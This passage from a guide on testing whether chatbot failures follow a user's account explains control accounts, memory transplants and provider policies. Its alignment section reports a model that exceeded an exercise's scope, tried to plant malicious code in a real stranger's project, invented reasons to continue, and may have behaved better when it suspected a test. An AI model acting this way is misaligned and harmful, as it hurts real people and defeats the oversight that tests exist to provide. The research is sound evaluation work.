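If a model treats both accounts as likely tests, both may look safer than they would in real use, but the comparison between them can still be fair. The greater risk is that only the control account looks like a test. Years of chats in the affected account make a prompt look genuine, while a new control account has nothing to suggest a real person. If the model is more careful with prompts that look like tests, the control account will get the better answer. The tester may then blame the difference on a particular memory in the affected account, when any believable history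 would have had the same effect.

None of these studies measured this effect on consumer chatbot accounts, so its size there is unknown. A placebo history guards against it by making the control account look used. Copying the original prompt exactly also helps, since a real person's message is less likely to read like an exam question. The account should have an ordinary name, because a model may treat a well-known auditor differently.

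### Terms of service, bot detection and privacy

Outside testers can also lose accounts before they collect any data. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts on X, but about a quarter failed verification, leaving 826. To keep those running, they used home internet connections in the right US states, spread out the sign-ups and added human-like pauses. The median account still provided only 12 days of data. Such losses do the most damage when a platform blocks more of one type of account than another, because the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable. The researchers found no sign that accounts in one condition disappeared sooner than those in another.

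Anyone who repeats Wang and colleagues' comparison of websites with APIs could face legal obstacles, because chatbots' terms may forbid browser automation. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US case about researchers who break a platform's terms. That case concerned a computer-crime law. It doesn't prevent a company from closing accounts, and it has no force in other countries. A small test run by hand avoids any ban on automation.

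Privacy limits how closely a control account can copy a real one. A user's history may contain medical details and information about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Moore and colleagues removed names with software, and eight team members read the selected excerpts to catch what it had missed. They couldn't do this reliably for the longer histories and did not release those. Replacing names may also have made the chats look artificial, because the software sometimes substituted a full name and professional title that nobody would use in casual conversation. The affected user can avoid sharing a history by running the comparison on their own account, once with memory on and once with it off.

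AI companies could make test accounts more realistic without exposing anyone's chats. In the journal version of their study, *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to explain how personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble the real population. Testers could then build control accounts from typical histories, though they would have to trust the company that the histories were typical.

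## What a result does and does not show about alignment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. A test with control accounts measures only how often the answers to certain prompts fail on certain accounts. Quite different faults can produce the same failure rates, and some have little to do with the model.

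### What each pattern leaves open

| Pattern | Explanations it leaves open | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts fail at similar rates | A fault in the weights, common instructions or serving software; the same harmful state on every account, perhaps because the tester copied it | Blank accounts; answers saved before the failure began |
| Only the affected account fails | A user-adaptive defect; a faulty server or an experimental group; a difference the provider intends; chance | Memory off; unrelated prompts; a check of the account's settings |
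| The failure stops when memory is off | A false note; a true note that the model misuses; a reaction to having any history; a model update at the same time | Memory back on; a transplant; a placebo |
| A transplant reproduces the failure | Something in the copied notes; a reaction to having any history | A placebo |
| A placebo history reproduces it too | A reaction to any history, or to its topic or personal tone; extra care on blank accounts because they look like tests | A second placebo on neutral technical matters |
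| The failure appears and vanishes over time | A staged release; a faulty server; memory that the product uses only sometimes; a change in the user's age category; ordinary noise | Every account at the same moments, over several days |

Misalignment isn't in the middle column because it isn't an alternative to the explanations listed there. A model's tendency to flatter could produce any of the first five patterns, depending on what the accounts contain.

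Neither the third nor the fourth pattern is conclusive on its own. Switching memory off may remove more than the notes, since the product may also drop its instruction to personalise answers, and Bensal and colleagues found that such wording raised failure rates by itself. Even after a successful transplant, the affected account could still be failing for another reason, so the tester needs both results.

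### Why a failing control account is worth more than a clean one

If a blank account fails in the same way as the affected account, the failure can happen without the affected user's state. One confirmed case is enough to show this. If the blank account doesn't fail, that doesn't show that the failure depends on the user's state. That state may be the cause, but so may a difference in server, region or experimental group, and a small number of runs may miss the failure by chance.

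Even if a blank account fails, the user's state may still contribute to the failure. If blank accounts fail 10% of the time and the affected account fails 50% of the time, the failure doesn't require the user's notes, but something about the account makes it five times as common.

In a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *Account guardrails are blocking OPEN-DOMAIN text ((urgent))*, a user reported that ChatGPT intermittently refused to recite a chant that is easy to find online, and that its stated reasons changed between attempts. An acquaintance in another country sent the same prompt within minutes and got the full text. From this one control, the user concluded that the guardrails discriminated against their account.

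Because the refusals were intermittent, the acquaintance may have been lucky. If ChatGPT refused everyone 60% of the time, one person trying once would get the chant in 40% of cases. The difference in country could also explain why the acquaintance got the chant. The user would have learned more if ChatGPT had refused the acquaintance too, because that would have shown that the refusals didn't depend on the user's account.

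It isn't clear which answer was the failure. Text that anyone can find on Google may still be under copyright, in which case the refusal was correct and the acquaintance's answer was the mistake. The user sensibly asked readers to try the prompt and to say whether they paid for ChatGPT.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
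| 1. The answers differ | Repeated runs at the same moments, with a gap too large to be chance | Yes |
| 2. The difference follows the account | The same gap on different days and devices, against several matched controls | Yes |
| 3. It follows one piece of account state | The failure stops when the tester removes that piece and returns with it; a transplant reproduces the failure and a placebo doesn't | Usually, if the user can see and edit that piece |
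| 4. A known mechanism produces it | Records of the text, model version and server behind the bad answers, plus a change to the suspected part that changes the failure rate | Rarely |
| 5. The model has a general misaligned tendency | The same kind of failure in many varied situations, most of which nobody picked because they had failed, with simpler explanations ruled out | In part |

Sticky routing can make the second claim true without making the third true, since a faulty server may keep handling the same account whatever that account's memory contains. The fifth claim doesn't depend on the second or third. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update affected everyone, so comparing accounts would have shown little difference.

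Outside tests usually go no further than the third claim. Even with matched accounts and synchronised prompts, Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm the model version or rule out hidden experiments or a product reacting to something like a browser fingerprint. Testers investigating memory also can't tell from the visible list of notes which ones the system added to a particular prompt. The provider's logs may contain that information. To identify a cause such as the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins, investigators also need the training records.

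Logs can also show how common a failure is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a batch of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found no other case as severe. No practical number of control accounts could have shown this, but the incident missed by the first scan shows that a log search can also be falsely reassuring.

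### Replaying an incident with one fact corrected

Someone with the full record of a failure can also replay it, changing only what the model has been told. AISI did this after an incident in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Someone who repeated the exercise once would have had about a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

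In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One possible explanation is that the model had made an honest mistake and would have stopped had it known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation as follows:

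1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. The testing software had condensed the model's earlier work into a summary, which is common in long tasks.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" in the summary. They then made up to 16 further edits, all bearing on whether the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. They resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no further edits to all 16. A simulator produced the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
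4. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is very likely above 88%. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. A direct order therefore had far more effect than the facts that justified it, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

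The summary works much like a chatbot's memory, since both put notes from earlier work into the model's input. A tester who swaps a note on a real account can't rule out that the product also changed something else. Here the researchers controlled the whole input, but they made the edits in random combinations, so the results don't show what any single edit did.

Replaying one incident many times can't establish a general tendency, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 different simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

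| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
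| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack an easier target. An outside tester who saw only the two attack counts, both zero, would miss this.

The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often raised the possibility that the exercise was an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet.

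These results are good evidence for the fifth claim about Mythos 5, at least within cybersecurity exercises. The mechanism is less certain. The researchers suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training records and call their evidence indirect.

### Differences that providers intend

Before calling a difference between accounts a defect, a tester should check whether the provider introduced it on purpose. Three current policies can produce different answers to identical prompts.

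| Policy | Who it covers | Effect | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens | Eligible accounts that OpenAI believes belong to someone under 18 | Less sensitive content, such as violent or romantic roleplay | The age category in the account settings |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Approved users doing defensive security work | Fewer refusals on some models | Approval tier, model and whether Daybreak is on for the request |
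| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Verified security professionals, in three tiers | Fewer blocks on security work with some recent models | Tier, and the workspace or role that has access |

The protections for teenagers are the most likely to mislead an ordinary tester. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates age from signals such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. A new control account therefore differs from an old account in at least one of these signals, even if both users gave the same date of birth.

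The age prediction can change, so an adult's account may be moved to the teenage version after a period of normal use. OpenAI emails the user when this happens, and the user can reverse it by verifying their age. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic switch in the other direction, which removes the protections with about a week's notice and is still being rolled out gradually. A user who missed the message could mistake a refusal that starts or stops overnight for a faulty model update.

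Access for security professionals depends on their account settings and the model they use, as well as on who they are. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default even after approval, so two approved colleagues can get different answers if only one has switched it on. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* treats a Claude account and a Claude Console account (used for the API) as separate organisations, and approval doesn't carry over between a customer's organisations. A researcher could therefore have access on the website but get refusals through the API. On Team plans every user gets access automatically, while on Enterprise plans administrators assign it by role.

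A policy can also be misapplied. If ChatGPT treats a 40-year-old as a teenager, the age estimate is wrong, but the model may be following its instructions. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block allowed security work for approved users, which would be a defect by the company's own standard. Someone may also think a policy is unfair even when it works as written, but their objection is to the provider's decision and isn't evidence that the model fails to act as intended.

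### Asking the chatbot to explain itself

A user who can't find such a policy may ask the chatbot why it treats them differently. *Does GPT tag users at the account level?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes one user's attempt to do this over about a month. ChatGPT suggested that the user might be in an experimental group and supplied labels such as "meta_trigger_loop" and "review_queue_routed". The user deleted all conversations and memory, asked again and got much the same answers. They also ran one prompt three times and treated the words that recurred as true.

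The user may well have been in an experiment, since OpenAI runs them on groups of users, but ChatGPT saying so isn't evidence of it. A model answers from its training and the text it receives, and there is no sign that this text included the account's experimental group. The model could therefore only guess, and a question like "Am I part of an experiment group?" can lead it to say yes. The user recognised this risk but found the answers too detailed and immediate to dismiss.

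Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that the tag is real, because the same question can reliably produce the same made-up answer. The story also survived when the user deleted all the stored data. The simplest explanation is that the questions produced it, but the user suspected that the tag lay deeper in the account, where deletion couldn't reach it. Asking the same questions from several strangers' blank accounts would help to distinguish these explanations. If ChatGPT told all of them that they were tagged, the labels wouldn't be evidence about this user. Other forum members said that ChatGPT had invented classifications for them too, and the user eventually gave up the theory.

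Models can also give bad explanations of their own answers even when they have the relevant information. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a project file containing instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, even though the year was 2026.

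All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The longer an attack lasted, the more often Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated. But when Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these runs, it judged that in 18 of them the evidence suggested the maintainer was real.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Most of the models tested said that an attack would harm a real person and then attacked anyway, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, that mismatch was clear in just three. A chatbot's explanation is still useful as a lead. If it mentions a saved note, the tester can look for the note, remove it and see whether the answers change.

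### A worked case

In an invented case, Maria asks a chatbot twice whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Both times it says yes and gives no warning. When she asks from her brother's account, it says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these tablets, and that she should ask a pharmacist. Maria suspects something is wrong with her account.

A tester defines a failure as any answer that leaves out the warning. The tester excludes Maria's original two answers from the count. All the accounts have the same plan, region and adult age category. The tester fixes the number of runs in advance, spreads them over three days and has the answers scored by someone who doesn't know which account they came from.

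| Step | Condition | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria's account | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| 1 | Three matched blank accounts | 15 of 180 | 8% |
| 2 | Maria's account, unrelated questions | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| 2 | One blank account, unrelated questions | 2 of 60 | 3% |
| 3 | Maria's account, memory off | 5 of 60 | 8% |
| 3 | Maria's account, memory back on | 31 of 60 | 52% |
| 4 | Maria's account without the note "User is a pharmacist" | 6 of 60 | 10% |
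| 5 | New account with the note "User is a pharmacist" | 29 of 60 | 48% |
| 5 | New account with the note "User is a librarian" | 6 of 60 | 10% |

Step 1 shows that the answers differ. The gap is 47 percentage points, about seven standard errors, and it appears on all three days. The blank accounts also fail sometimes, so the failure doesn't require anything stored about Maria.

**Step 2** makes a faulty server less likely, because Maria's account does about as well as a blank one on other questions.

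In step 3, the failure rate falls to that of the blank accounts when memory is off and rises again when memory is turned back on. This suggests that the higher failure rate comes from memory rather than from an experimental group.

Step 4 narrows the cause to one note in the chatbot's memory. Maria isn't a pharmacist, but her sister is, and Maria once asked the chatbot to improve her sister's CV. Removing only that note almost eliminates the gap.

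Step 5 shows that the note is enough to cause the failure on a new account. A note about a different job has little or no effect, so just having a memory doesn't cause the failure.

A pharmacist would already know about the interaction, so a short answer would have been defensible if the note had been true. The main error is therefore in the stored data. To find out whether the error is isolated, the tester opens ten more accounts and asks each for help with a sister's CV. On seven of them, the product saves the sister's job as the user's own. The failure on Maria's account therefore probably began in memory software that all accounts share.

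The tester can now support the third claim, that the difference follows one false note. The tester has only partly established the fourth, because the provider would have to examine the memory software to find out why it confuses users with their relatives. None of this shows that the model has a general misaligned tendency.

Maria can delete the note, which should bring her failure rate down to about that of a blank account. But even on blank accounts, the model omits the warning about one time in 12. To learn whether the model handles drug interactions poorly in general, the tester would need to try many other combinations of medicines, choosing them before seeing any answers.
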